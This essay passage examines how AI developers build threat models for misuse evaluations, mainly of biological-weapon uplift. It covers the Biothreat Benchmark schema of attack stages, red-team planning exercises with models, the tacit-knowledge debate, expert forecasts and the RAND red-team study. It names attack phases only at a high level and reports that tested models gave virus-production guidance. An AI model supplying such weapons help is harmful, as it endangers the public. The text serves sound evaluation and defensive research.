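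Another approach is to have people plan the whole attack, so that their choices at one step constrain the next. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes such an exercise for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each scenario specified the attacker, the goal and the available resources, and participants wrote a first-person plan covering every phase. On the second day, one group returned to its plans for four hours with access to a model. Facilitators removed phrases that revealed the model's help, presumably so that assessors could not tell which plans had used it. The exercise produced 6,829 conversations with the model. This kind of exercise accounts for dependence between steps better than separate questions do, but a coherent plan may still fail when someone tries to carry it out.

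### Building the Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework

Few teams have published much about how they made their maps. An exception is *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (2025), by Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues at the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group. They mapped how someone might develop and use a bacterial weapon, and derived test questions from the map.

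Ackerman and colleagues started from a criticism of existing biological benchmarks, which tend to be long lists of unconnected questions. A model that fails 75% of the questions would get a reassuring overall score, even if its correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. They also objected that such benchmarks do not distinguish a state's questions from those of a small extremist cell, and that they neglect the parts of an attack that involve little biology.

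To avoid these problems, the team built a hierarchy. The broadest level consists of categories of activity, which divide into elements and then tasks. Each task has queries, which are questions an attacker might need to answer. Each query leads to one or more prompts, the exact words an evaluator enters into a model. If a model gives a worrying answer, the evaluator can trace it to a particular part of the attack.

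The team drafted the categories and elements from the literature and its own experience. Ten biosecurity experts with a mix of technical and operational backgrounds then reviewed the draft for anything missing or wrong. Their current and former employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, the US National Intelligence Council, the University of Maryland School of Medicine and a microbiology institute at the University of Birmingham.

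Still, as far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody in the project has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. They argue that people who have assessed real threats for governments probably know more about the history of biological weapons than most attackers do. That seems right, but this knowledge helps less with methods that have never been used, and they concede that attackers may be more strongly motivated to find those.

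The finished structure has 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks:

| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination (whether to seek such a weapon, and why) | 3 | 15 | 181 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 |
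| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Operational security (avoiding discovery) | 3 | 13 | 95 |
| **Total** | **27** | **117** | **1,361** |

About a third of the tasks (40 of 117) belong to bioweapon determination, target selection, attack enhancement and operational security. A benchmark with only microbiology questions would miss most of these tasks.

#### Why a schema replaced the chain

The team first called its map a "biothreat chain" but renamed it a "schema" after the experts' review, because the process often loops back or branches into alternative routes, even though some elements usually happen in order. For example, an attacker might choose an agent to suit a target, or the reverse. Operational security applies throughout.

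OpenAI has used a simpler structure. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes questions that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covering five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Five stages are easier to test and compare across models. But an evaluator who takes the sequence literally may assume that an attacker who fails at one stage will give up, when the attacker could go back and choose another route.

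Ackerman and colleagues attach no probabilities to their schema, so evaluators cannot use it to calculate the effect of a model's help, as they can in the fraud example. *ABC-Bench* recommends tasks that match individual steps, so that evaluators can estimate a model's ability to complete an entire pathway. To make that estimate with the schema, evaluators would have to choose particular routes through it and estimate the chance of success at each step.

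Provatas and colleagues criticise the framework for concentrating on tasks and not covering the whole misuse lifecycle. This seems a little unfair, since its nine categories run from deciding to seek a weapon to using it. Their own BioVeil MATRIX adapts ATT&CK's structure to biology, with 10 tactics and 22 techniques. It catalogues how AI systems might assist misuse and deliberately leaves out biological agents and routes to a weapon. That makes it safer to publish, but it cannot show which obstacle stops an attacker.

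#### Tasks and queries

The team also asked the ten experts to list tasks specific to biological weapons that would remain necessary for at least five years, so that the map would not go out of date with each new technology. The experts marked each task as essential or preferred, and as technical, operational or both. They noted whether it depended on the agent, the objective or the route. They also estimated how much AI could help with it, from "none" to "extensive". Ackerman and colleagues call these estimates "hardly a definitive judgment".

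Evaluators can use these labels to shorten the list of possible bottlenecks, but they still need evidence of how difficult each task is to choose between them. The labels do not record how often attackers fail at a task. A task can be essential and suited to AI but also easy without it, and AI help with such a task changes little.

Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote 2,991 queries. At least three people worked on each task, including at least one expert. Five people, including at least two experts, worked on each task that the experts thought AI might help with extensively.

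The non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability with little or no technical training in biology. Ackerman and colleagues included them because information that is useless to a state weapons scientist may be a breakthrough for a beginner, and because they consider low-skilled attackers more likely both to attempt an attack and to benefit from a model. A specialist may also struggle to think of the questions a beginner would ask.

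These participants were an imperfect substitute for novice attackers. They included a doctoral candidate in criminology and terrorism and a master's student in nonproliferation, who knew far more than most beginners about how such attacks work. The paper does not separate the experts' queries from the non-experts', so readers cannot tell whether including both groups produced a better set.

The researchers then cut the 2,991 queries to 1,361. They dropped queries that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates in meaning, and set aside some that were actually finished prompts. They also removed questions about terrorism in general, keeping them for possible use in other benchmarks. This keeps the benchmark focused on biology, but it could miss bottlenecks that are not biological. In the fraud example, the bottleneck was laundering, which is common to many crimes.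 A group planning a biological attack could likewise fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor secrecy, and this benchmark would not measure a model's general help with such problems.

#### Why the task list is withheld

The team published the names of the categories but restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because the list could serve as a "blueprint" for an attack. After a further review, the team also removed the details of the last four categories from the public schema. People with an established record in AI safety can request the full schema.

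The caution is reasonable, but it limits outside criticism because readers can see that production has 20 tasks but cannot check whether the experts missed any.

### From queries to a working benchmark

Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, turned the map into prompts in three ways. People wrote some prompts through a web-based process, participants in a red-teaming exercise produced others, and the team took the rest from existing benchmarks. The team planned for red-teaming participants of differing technical and operational ability to play attackers in realistic scenarios, partly to find prompts that spanned several tasks.

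These methods produced over 7,000 candidate prompts. The team removed duplicates, checked quality and tested whether each prompt was "diagnostic" of uplift, meaning that someone using traditional search tools could not easily answer it. This left 1,010 prompts.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, list four reasons why a prompt might count as diagnostic:

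- the information might not be on the web at all
- the question was too complex for simple searches
- finding the full answer would take a long time, possibly several hours
- a search gave an inaccurate answer

These obstacles differ in importance. A few hours of searching would hardly stop an attacker who has a month, so a model that answers a question in less time doesn't remove a bottleneck. An inaccurate search result could do more to stop an attacker who doesn't realise it is wrong. The comparison also excludes other AI models, which NIST's draft guidance counts among the tools an attacker already has. A model could therefore appear dangerous on this benchmark while adding nothing to what existing models provide.

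In a pilot, the team ran the benchmark on one unnamed, openly available model and obtained 942 answers that could be evaluated. Fifteen people rated them, including microbiologists, biosecurity specialists and people who knew how terrorists and states conduct covert operations. On scales from 0 to 10, the answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy and 4.8 for completeness. The model was usually right but often left out steps or detail that an attacker would need. About 10% of the answers exceeded the lower of two thresholds for overall risk, and 1.6% exceeded the higher one. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk. That conclusion covers only one model, from 2025 or earlier, and only its written answers about bacteria, not AI agents that can operate laboratory equipment.

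The pilot is less informative about where along the path a model helps most, which the map was supposed to show. The share of answers above the lower threshold ranged from 3.4% for operational security to 19.4% for target selection. The published percentages imply that these shares represent roughly 1 of 29 answers and 12 of 62. Ackerman and colleagues found no drastic difference between categories and suggested that the developer apply safeguards to all of them. With so few answers in some categories, the pilot could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also could not show whether the risky answers concerned steps where attackers usually fail, because the experts only rated the answers and nobody attempted the tasks.

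## What domain experts and operators each contribute

An AI developer can list the steps of an attack from published papers, but the papers seldom record how often a competent person fails at each step or why real attackers gave up. Domain experts often know where people fail, and operators often know why attackers abandon a plan or choose a simpler one.

### What domain experts know

Written instructions for laboratory work leave a lot out. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives the example of moving liquid with a pipette, a precise dropper that any biology student has used. The instructions may say to pipette gently, but how gently depends on the material, the volume and the instrument. Experienced researchers adjust by feel. Beginners following the same instructions can ruin a sample without knowing why, and Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts.

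Someone who has done the work can tell an evaluator which published instructions usually fail, and this can save the cost of testing the wrong step. *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, covers specialised software such as programs that design proteins. It recommends starting with the scientific literature and expert advice, and commissioning tests only where these sources leave the question open. Tests are expensive, and a test in which a tool completes a step towards a weapon can show other people how to complete it.

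Smith and colleagues also write that it is unclear which steps are the greatest bottleneck in developing a biological weapon. Specialists as a group have not settled the question, although an evaluator who asks a single expert will probably get a confident answer.

Evaluations also need domain experts to judge which answers are correct. A model can give fluent instructions that contain a fatal mistake. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* refers to recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert could not have identified. An evaluator with no training in biology is no better placed than a novice attacker to spot such errors, and may count an answer as dangerous help when it would not work. An evaluator who marks answers against a key may also make the opposite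 mistake and reject an unusual method that would work. A good biologist should catch more of both mistakes, but can still be wrong about a procedure nobody has tried.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea of tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words, to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, used the idea in 1945 to explain how buyers and sellers act on local understanding they can't fully express. Polanyi argued in 1966 that scientists depend on know-how passed on through tradition and practice as well as on explicit methods.

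Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, argues that without such know-how even detailed written instructions are not enough to make a biological weapon. Her main evidence is the Soviet programme. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and a smallpox weapon, then sent detailed protocols and samples to other facilities for production. Staff there could not make either weapon until the designers came to help. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, producing the anthrax weapon took five years. The visiting scientists filled the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the protocol to the site's equipment, staff and conditions took another three years of experiments, and the result still differed from the original weapon.

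According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, tacit knowledge takes several forms. Some is personal, and people may not know they have it. Some is spread across a team, so that no member has all of it and most of it is lost when the team breaks up. Some lies in the habits of an organisation. If she is right, a lone attacker lacks more than manual skill, and a model that coaches one person at a bench does not solve most of the problem.

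By contrast, Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that safety assessments give a false sense of security when they treat the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their case study is the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb with information from the internet and no real scientific training. He had to choose between methods and solve problems that his sources had not covered, and he kept notes on his work. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses.

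They also held long conversations with three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from synthetic DNA.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. For Brent and McKelvey, know-how stops being tacit once somebody can express it in words. They propose breaking supposedly tacit knowledge into separate abilities and checking whether a model can explain each one. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, takes a similar view when it warns that AI tools can substitute for previously tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this reduces tacit knowledge to a collection of laboratory tips. Unlike tips, what scientists do unconsciously can't be written down, so a model has no text to learn it from.

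Neither side's evidence fully supports its conclusion. The Soviet cases involved production at state facilities, and a small group might need to make far less. Breivik worked in chemistry, where, as Olvera points out, a trace of contamination usually doesn't matter. In biology, a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture. Breivik's case is also a single success, and people who tried something similar and gave up seldom publish their notes. The conversations with the models show that the models could give instructions, but not that a beginner could carry them out.

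The Breivik case does show that a motivated person can acquire difficult technical skills by practising, without a mentor. This suggests that evaluators would learn more by asking whether a model reduces the number of failures before an attacker learns a skill than by asking whether it "has" tacit knowledge. A model cannot pass on the feel of a pipette, but it might reduce failures by explaining why an attempt went wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems but doubts that novices could tell good advice from bad. Novices could sometimes find out by trying the advice. How much that helps depends on how quickly a failure shows and how much material each attempt uses, which a domain expert would know.

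People with laboratory experience also disagree about how demanding the work is. One reader who had handled DNA replied to Olvera that the essay was slightly exaggerated, because ordinary care is enough for most materials and first-year students learn to deal with the measurement problems it describes. The same reader dismissed Olvera's main historical case, the sect Aum Shinrikyo, as freakishly incompetent. The sect had great wealth and its team included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, yet it harmed nobody when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but an evaluator who consulted only this reader would have built a rather different threat model from one who consulted only Olvera's sources.

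Automation may also weaken the barrier that tacit knowledge creates. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts whom Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. At present, experts have to calibrate an automated laboratory for each new kind of work. A threat model that treats tacit knowledge as a barrier should therefore state and date that assumption so that someone rechecks it later.

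Experts agree more about what to do next. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe scientists who use AI tools in real experiments and record where the tools help. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks based on everything a technical project needs to succeed. Either would improve on textbook questions, which, according to Olvera, still make up most biological evaluations of AI models.

### Which outside experts developers name

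Developers' policies contain few firm commitments to have outsiders check their threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on "third-party validation of risk models", which is close to the same thing:

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, Meta, OpenAI |
| 10% | Microsoft |
| 0% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Nvidia |

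Even the top scores deserve some caution. The assessors single out a passage in Anthropic's framework where the company says it expects audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling. But that passage is about protecting Anthropic's models from theft, and the assessors found no equivalent for the company's main risk domains, such as biological weapons.

Companies promise to seek advice more readily than they promise to let others check their work. Anthropic promises to ask outside experts for input when it develops and conducts its assessments. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, will seek such advice "as deemed appropriate", and Meta involves outside experts "where relevant". G42 and Meta could both keep their word without consulting anyone about a particular model. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has promised.

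A few developers do identify their advisers. In its technical report on the Nova models, Amazon (2025) names Deloitte, which had absorbed the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, as an adviser on biology. It also names Nemesys Insights, which used eight experts with operational and technological knowledge. Readers can therefore see that Amazon sought both kinds of knowledge.

The names also show how small this field is. Gryphon Scientific worked with OpenAI on its biological questions, and Nemesys Insights built the biothreat schema with Frontier Design. A firm that advises several developers can spread both good practice and its own mistakes among them. If two developers hired the same advisers and arrived at similar threat models, their agreement would be poor evidence that either model was right.

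Readers also need to know when the experts became involved. An expert who helps write the threat model can point out a missing step. If the expert only grades a model's answers to a finished list of questions, the step will probably stay missing.

### What operators know

Much of an attack takes place away from the laboratory or the keyboard. The attackers have to recruit people they can trust, pay for things without attracting attention, pick a target and avoid the police while they prepare. The fraud investigator who knew that the gang could launder only 25 payments a year contributed this kind of knowledge.

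In *Sandpaper Socks*, a short talk to AI safety researchers, Frontier Design AI adviser Olivia Shoemaker argues that scientific performance is "necessary but insufficient" for measuring real-world risk. Her central example is a terrorist group choosing a chemical agent. The group may prefer a less effective agent if that gives it a better chance of finishing its preparations without the police noticing. An evaluator who thinks only about the science might miss this and assume that the group will want the most lethal agent it can get. Shoemaker also asks why the group would use a chemical weapon at all if it could get something easier.

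Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a group is choosing between two methods of attack, and its chance of completing the technical work is independent of its chance of avoiding discovery.

| | Completes the work | Avoids discovery | Succeeds overall | Damage if successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More damaging method | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Simpler method | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 5 |

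Now suppose a model doubles the group's chance of completing the technical work for the more damaging method, from 0.2 to 0.4. The overall chance of success with that method rises from 0.02 to 0.04. If the group mainly wants its attack to succeed, it will still choose the simpler method, and the model makes no difference. If the group wants to maximize expected damage, it would have chosen the more damaging method even without the model (0.02 × 100 = 2, against 0.30 × 5 = 1.5), and the expected damage doubles to 4.

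A scientific test would give the same result in both cases. To interpret that result, the evaluator has to know what such groups want and how much risk they accept, which a counter-terrorism officer is more likely to know than a chemist. Testing only the more damaging method would also miss a model that made the simpler one more reliable.

The two chances are not independent, because secrecy makes the technical work harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that covert weapons programmes are typically organised to prevent detection in ways that hinder learning. She takes cases such as Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo to suggest that even the prospect of an inspection or a police visit can lead a programme to stop work, move its equipment and perhaps destroy documents and part of its stock. Biological material does not tolerate such disruption well. A microbiologist who estimates a group's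 chance of success may be assuming that its laboratory stays in one place.

Frontier Design deals with this dependence by putting operational and scientific experts in small teams that work together throughout the day, which seems sensible. The operator can object that a purchase would attract attention, the scientist can say whether a substitute would work, and the operator can then reconsider the plan. If the two filled in separate questionnaires, each might answer about a different attack. Shoemaker says the firm also includes operational questions in all its evaluations for large AI developers, such as why an attacker would choose such a weapon, how they would keep the project secret and how they would select a target.

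There is little public evidence for the practice. Shoemaker's examples are hypothetical because confidentiality agreements cover much of the firm's work, and she did not compare mixed teams with teams of scientists alone in the talk. Frontier Design sells these evaluations, and she ended by inviting collaboration and job applications. Her reasoning is sound even without the firm's results, and the history of covert programmes supports it. But outsiders cannot tell how often operators change the conclusion of an evaluation, or whether a few hours of their advice would be as useful as a full day in a team.

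Her use of the word "necessary" is also open to question. A model that is poor at chemistry could still help a group raise money, find recruits or plan its movements, and the group might then use a method that needs little chemistry. Chemical and biological weapons clearly require some scientific success, but that success need not come from the model. A developer that tested operational help only after a model passed a science test could miss the risk from a group that already had a chemist.

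### Penetration testers and incident responders

Operators in computer security have long played the attacker, and Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should adopt much of their practice. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. No AI paper reported planning before the engagement, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software, while no cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component.

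Cyber red teams practise "adversary emulation", imitating a realistic attacker instead of trying whatever comes to mind. They agree rules of engagement with the client beforehand, and they have shared libraries of tools and established procedures for reporting vulnerabilities. Sinha and colleagues think their most important practice is looking at the whole system, because an attacker takes the easiest way in, whether through the AI model or the software around it.

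This position paper offers an argument and recommendations but does not test whether combined teams find more. It is also mainly about attacks on AI systems rather than misuse.

Penetration testers are still useful in misuse evaluations because they have completed the kind of operation the evaluator is trying to represent. They can judge whether a route suggested by an AI model would set off an alarm, or whether attackers could easily bypass a task that looks difficult in a benchmark. Adversary emulation also requires them to decide whom they are imitating, so they can use the attacker profile to choose how to act. A tester imitating the criminal group in the hospital example would wait, try again and divide up the work, while one imitating the lone attacker would have to stop when the money ran out.

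Incident responders investigate break-ins and help the victims recover, so they see what intruders did once inside, where they wasted time and which mistakes gave them away. An evaluator could ask responders whether intruders more often fail to get in or fail to do anything valuable afterwards. A penetration tester's record would be a poor guide to that, because testers are usually more skilled than the attackers developers worry about most.

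Because penetration testers have the target's permission, they don't have to launder money, rely on accomplices who might betray them or worry about prison, so they may underrate how much these things slow criminals down. Incident responders know more about criminals, but only about those whose intrusions somebody detected. A threat model for ransomware would benefit from both, and probably from a fraud investigator who can advise on the payment.

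Skill at breaking into computers does not carry over to other fields. Sinha and colleagues advise cyber red teams to consult chemists or virologists when an exercise covers AI-assisted weapons, and psychologists or sociologists when it covers psychological harm.

### The limits of experience

Outside computer security, few if any consultants have carried out the attacks they help to model. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledged this about their biothreat schema. A counter-terrorism officer learns from plots that the authorities discovered, which presumably involved more careless people than undiscovered plots did, so the officer may overestimate how hard it is to avoid detection. A virologist may underestimate how hard an attack would be, having always worked with proper equipment, trained colleagues and no need to hide.

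Experience can also tie people to old methods. Shoemaker wants to get beyond the risks that experts have been discussing for 30 years, and Frontier Design sometimes pairs scientists with science-fiction novelists and people from the film industry. The title of her talk comes from an exercise in which participants suggest uses for socks made of sandpaper. At first nearly everybody suggests sanding something, but in a longer, more structured session one person invented a cult based on wearing them.

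The exercise shows that people have stranger ideas when they have more time. These ideas may not make a threat model more accurate, since most strange plans are bad and attackers can see that too. Somebody has to discard the plans that no attacker would try. That person will probably be an operator, who may also discard a promising new method because nobody has used it before. It would be better to keep the unfamiliar ideas that are physically and practically possible, and test a few of them, than to let the most experienced person choose.

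Specialists may also overrate their own field. A virologist might think the main bottleneck is the virology, while a police officer might think it is buying the equipment. An evaluator who consulted only one of them would have no reason to doubt the answer. This bias is hard to distinguish from knowledge, because people have good reason to take the difficulties they know best seriously. Forecasts are a better test because they can eventually be checked against what happened.

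### How well experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes the largest study of this kind in biology. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. It first asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether or not AI improved, and then how their answer would change if AI models reached particular levels of ability.

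The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems in troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect a model to do that until after 2030.

The institute then arranged the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most experts had predicted. A second ability that most experts had placed between 2030 and 2040, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

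The experts seemed well qualified. More than three quarters had doctorates, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and some ran laboratories at leading universities. The superforecasters made much the same mistake, so a lack of forecasting skill does not explain it. More likely, the question was mainly about the pace of AI development, on which biologists have no special authority. A developer that relied on these forecasts would have left expert-level troubleshooting out of its threat model for years, an error it could have avoided by running the test on a current model.

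The risk estimates are harder to check, and some seem inconsistent. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, which is slightly lower than the figure for a high score on a written test. The difference is small and may be noise, or the experts may have taken the test score as a sign of much broader ability. Either way, evaluators should not treat such figures as precise enough to rank two dangers.

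These estimates also depended heavily on obstacles outside the model. In the influenza scenario, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If the experts are right about how well these controls work, a threat model that omits them could overstate the danger about threefold.

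The panel was better suited to some of these questions than to others. The institute recruited from molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks, where it was unlikely to find many counter-terrorism officers. But the chance of a deliberate epidemic depends on how many people would attempt one and how many of them the authorities would stop, and most of the experts were probably generalists on those questions too.

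A later survey by the institute gives some reason to doubt that experts' conditional estimates predict how they would change their minds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after o3 had matched the virologists. The earlier estimates implied a risk of about 1.5% at that point, but the median answer was 0.3%, even though the question covered a slightly wider range of disasters. The comparison is only suggestive because the two panels contained different people, and some in the second may not have known about o3's result.

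Parry and colleagues mainly tested whether their respondents could predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks. The median virologist expected 30% of the novices to complete all three tasks with the internet alone and 40% with both the internet and AI models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and biosecurity experts fell between the two groups. The 15 most accurate forecasters included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

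Chance could account for part of this, because there were only 17 virologists. The difference between their forecasts for novices with AI and everyone else's narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the evidence for a difference was weaker for novices without AI. But when the researchers resampled their data, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time.

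The virologists overestimated how many novices would succeed, so they understated the difficulty of their own field rather than exaggerating it. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn, as one would expect if much of their skill is tacit. If so, the people who know a procedure best may be poor judges of how a beginner will cope with it, even though they can explain why the beginner failed. Evaluators can make better use of virologists' knowledge by asking them to watch novices work and diagnose their mistakes than by asking them for predictions.

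## What goes wrong when one team builds the model alone

The virologists who misjudged the novices were well qualified, and asking more virologists would probably have produced the same mistake. A team that writes a threat model alone has the same problem with every part of it. Its members usually have the same employer, training and deadline, so they tend to leave out the same things, and no one on the team can notice what is missing.

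Intelligence analysts call it mirror-imaging when someone assumes that an adversary reasons as they do. AI evaluators are mostly careful, well-read people who check what a chatbot tells them. If they imagine an attacker who does the same, they may conclude that an unreliable model is little help, because the attacker would have to look everything up anyway. They may also think the model is redundant because they assume the attacker can find and understand a journal article. A real attacker might trust a wrong answer and fail, or might use the model to get a plain explanation of a paper they couldn't have read on their own. The mistake can therefore make the estimate of danger too high or too low, and more careful reasoning doesn't correct it if the assumption about the attacker stays the same.

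A team also comes to favour threats that are easy to test. A multiple-choice question about virology takes almost no effort to run, but nobody has an easy test of whether a model would help a violent group stay together for a year. A team short of time will write the virology question, and after a few rounds its threat model describes the threats it already has tests for.

The software can have the same effect on a team, because red-teaming tools come with threat models built in. CSET found that flexible frameworks, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, let testers change the threat model, but only if they supply their own data and write their own code. Testers who cannot program may have to accept the threats the tool's makers had in mind. Fraud investigators and counter-terrorism officers quite likely cannot program, so a developer could consult one and still lose their advice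 when somebody has to turn it into a test.

Teams also tend to leave out steps that none of their members has performed. Leaving out an obstacle has the same effect as assuming that attackers always overcome it. In the invoice fraud example, evaluators who forgot the company's payment checks would expect 40 successes a year instead of 20. Leaving out a shortcut makes the attack look too hard.

### How many threats a team misses

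Software researchers can measure how many threats a team misses, because they can list the threats to a known program and check the team's findings against that list. AI misuse has no such list, so these software experiments are the closest available measure of the problem.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed master's students in computer science who used STRIDE to analyse an online publishing system for newspapers. In the main part of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams of three to five, and each team spent about 25 hours. On average, a team found 21 genuine threats, missed 39, and reported 5 threats that were wrong. The share of genuine threats found averaged 36% across the teams.

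About four in five of the threats that the teams wrote down were correct, so a manager who read one of these lists would see mostly sensible entries and find the omissions hard to spot. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty. The researchers got the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed, and the final exams confirmed this. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them.

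Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of genuine threats it found. In a third year, four new teams spent about 74 hours each on a version of the system with some security built in, and found 31% of the threats. Their diagrams of the system were much larger, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that teams would miss fewer threats if they worked longer.

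Before using STRIDE, those four teams were explicitly asked to write requirements for logging in and for what each user could do. All four neglected the login requirements and assumed that the system already knew who everybody was. None wrote a rule about deleting information. After working through STRIDE's checklists, they covered passwords, expired sessions and suspicious login attempts. A checklist can evidently recover steps that a team has skipped, as long as its writer thought of them.

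The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in Microsoft's catalogue. A realistic threat missing from the catalogue would have counted as an error, and nobody could have been marked down for missing it. The true share of missed threats may therefore be higher. The participants were also students, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to an analyst working alone, so the study cannot show whether teams do better than individuals.

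Few experiments count the threats that teams miss. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) counted the correct and incorrect threats that teams reported but, unlike the experiment it repeated, did not count the ones they missed. Missed threats are hard to count because doing so requires a full list of what there was to find.

Professionals may do better, but there is little evidence. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, one team documented 27 threats and another, using a different version of STRIDE, documented 13. The longer list was hardly more useful, because the researchers found that 15 of its entries lacked the detail needed to judge them, which left 12.

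### Agreement that comes from the same mistake

If one team finds 36% of the threats, several teams should find more between them. Two teams would find 59% (1 − 0.64²) and five would find 89%, assuming each team has a 36% chance of finding any given threat, independently of the others. Scandariato and colleagues looked at the two categories with the most omissions and saw no particular threat that the teams kept missing. This suggests that the omissions were fairly scattered and that extra teams would have caught many of them.

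Research at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute is less encouraging. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, describes a study in which more than 250 people, from beginners to professionals, analysed an aircraft maintenance application and a drone. They used three methods:

- STRIDE
- Security Cards, a deck of cards that prompts people to brainstorm about attackers' motives, resources and methods
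- Persona non Grata, in which participants invent a particular attacker, with goals and skills, and work out what that person would do

None of the three methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Some kinds of threat were missed by every team that used a particular method, so another team using it would probably have missed them too. The calculation above fails in that case because the teams' omissions are not independent.

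The persona teams are the most instructive for misuse evaluation, because evaluators who start from an attacker profile work in much the same way. *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*, the institute's later account of this research, reports that these teams agreed with one another more than the other teams did, but tended to find only a subset of the types of threat. They agreed partly because they overlooked the same things, so their agreement was not a reliable sign of quality. STRIDE teams gave inconsistent results that seemed to depend on their members' background and experience. Teams with Security Cards found almost every type of threat, along with many false positives.

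Suppose five experts each have a 70% chance of being right about whether a step is difficult. If they judge independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they all take their answer from the same textbook, it is 30%, and someone watching the meeting couldn't tell the two cases apart. A single team is closer to the second case, particularly if its members have been discussing the question with each other for a year.

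### RAND's red-team study

An experiment by Mouton, Lucas and Guest shows how much can depend on who is in the team, although its main purpose was to test whether the language models of summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. They describe it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and RAND announced the results in a newsletter dated 25 January 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*

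The researchers wrote four scenarios, each specifying an attacker's aims, resources, location and target population. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a radical domestic group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company trying to create favourable conditions for another party's war. Twelve cells of three people played these attackers, with three cells assigned to each scenario. One cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Each cell had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member. The cells could not use printed material, dark-web sites or sources in languages other than English.

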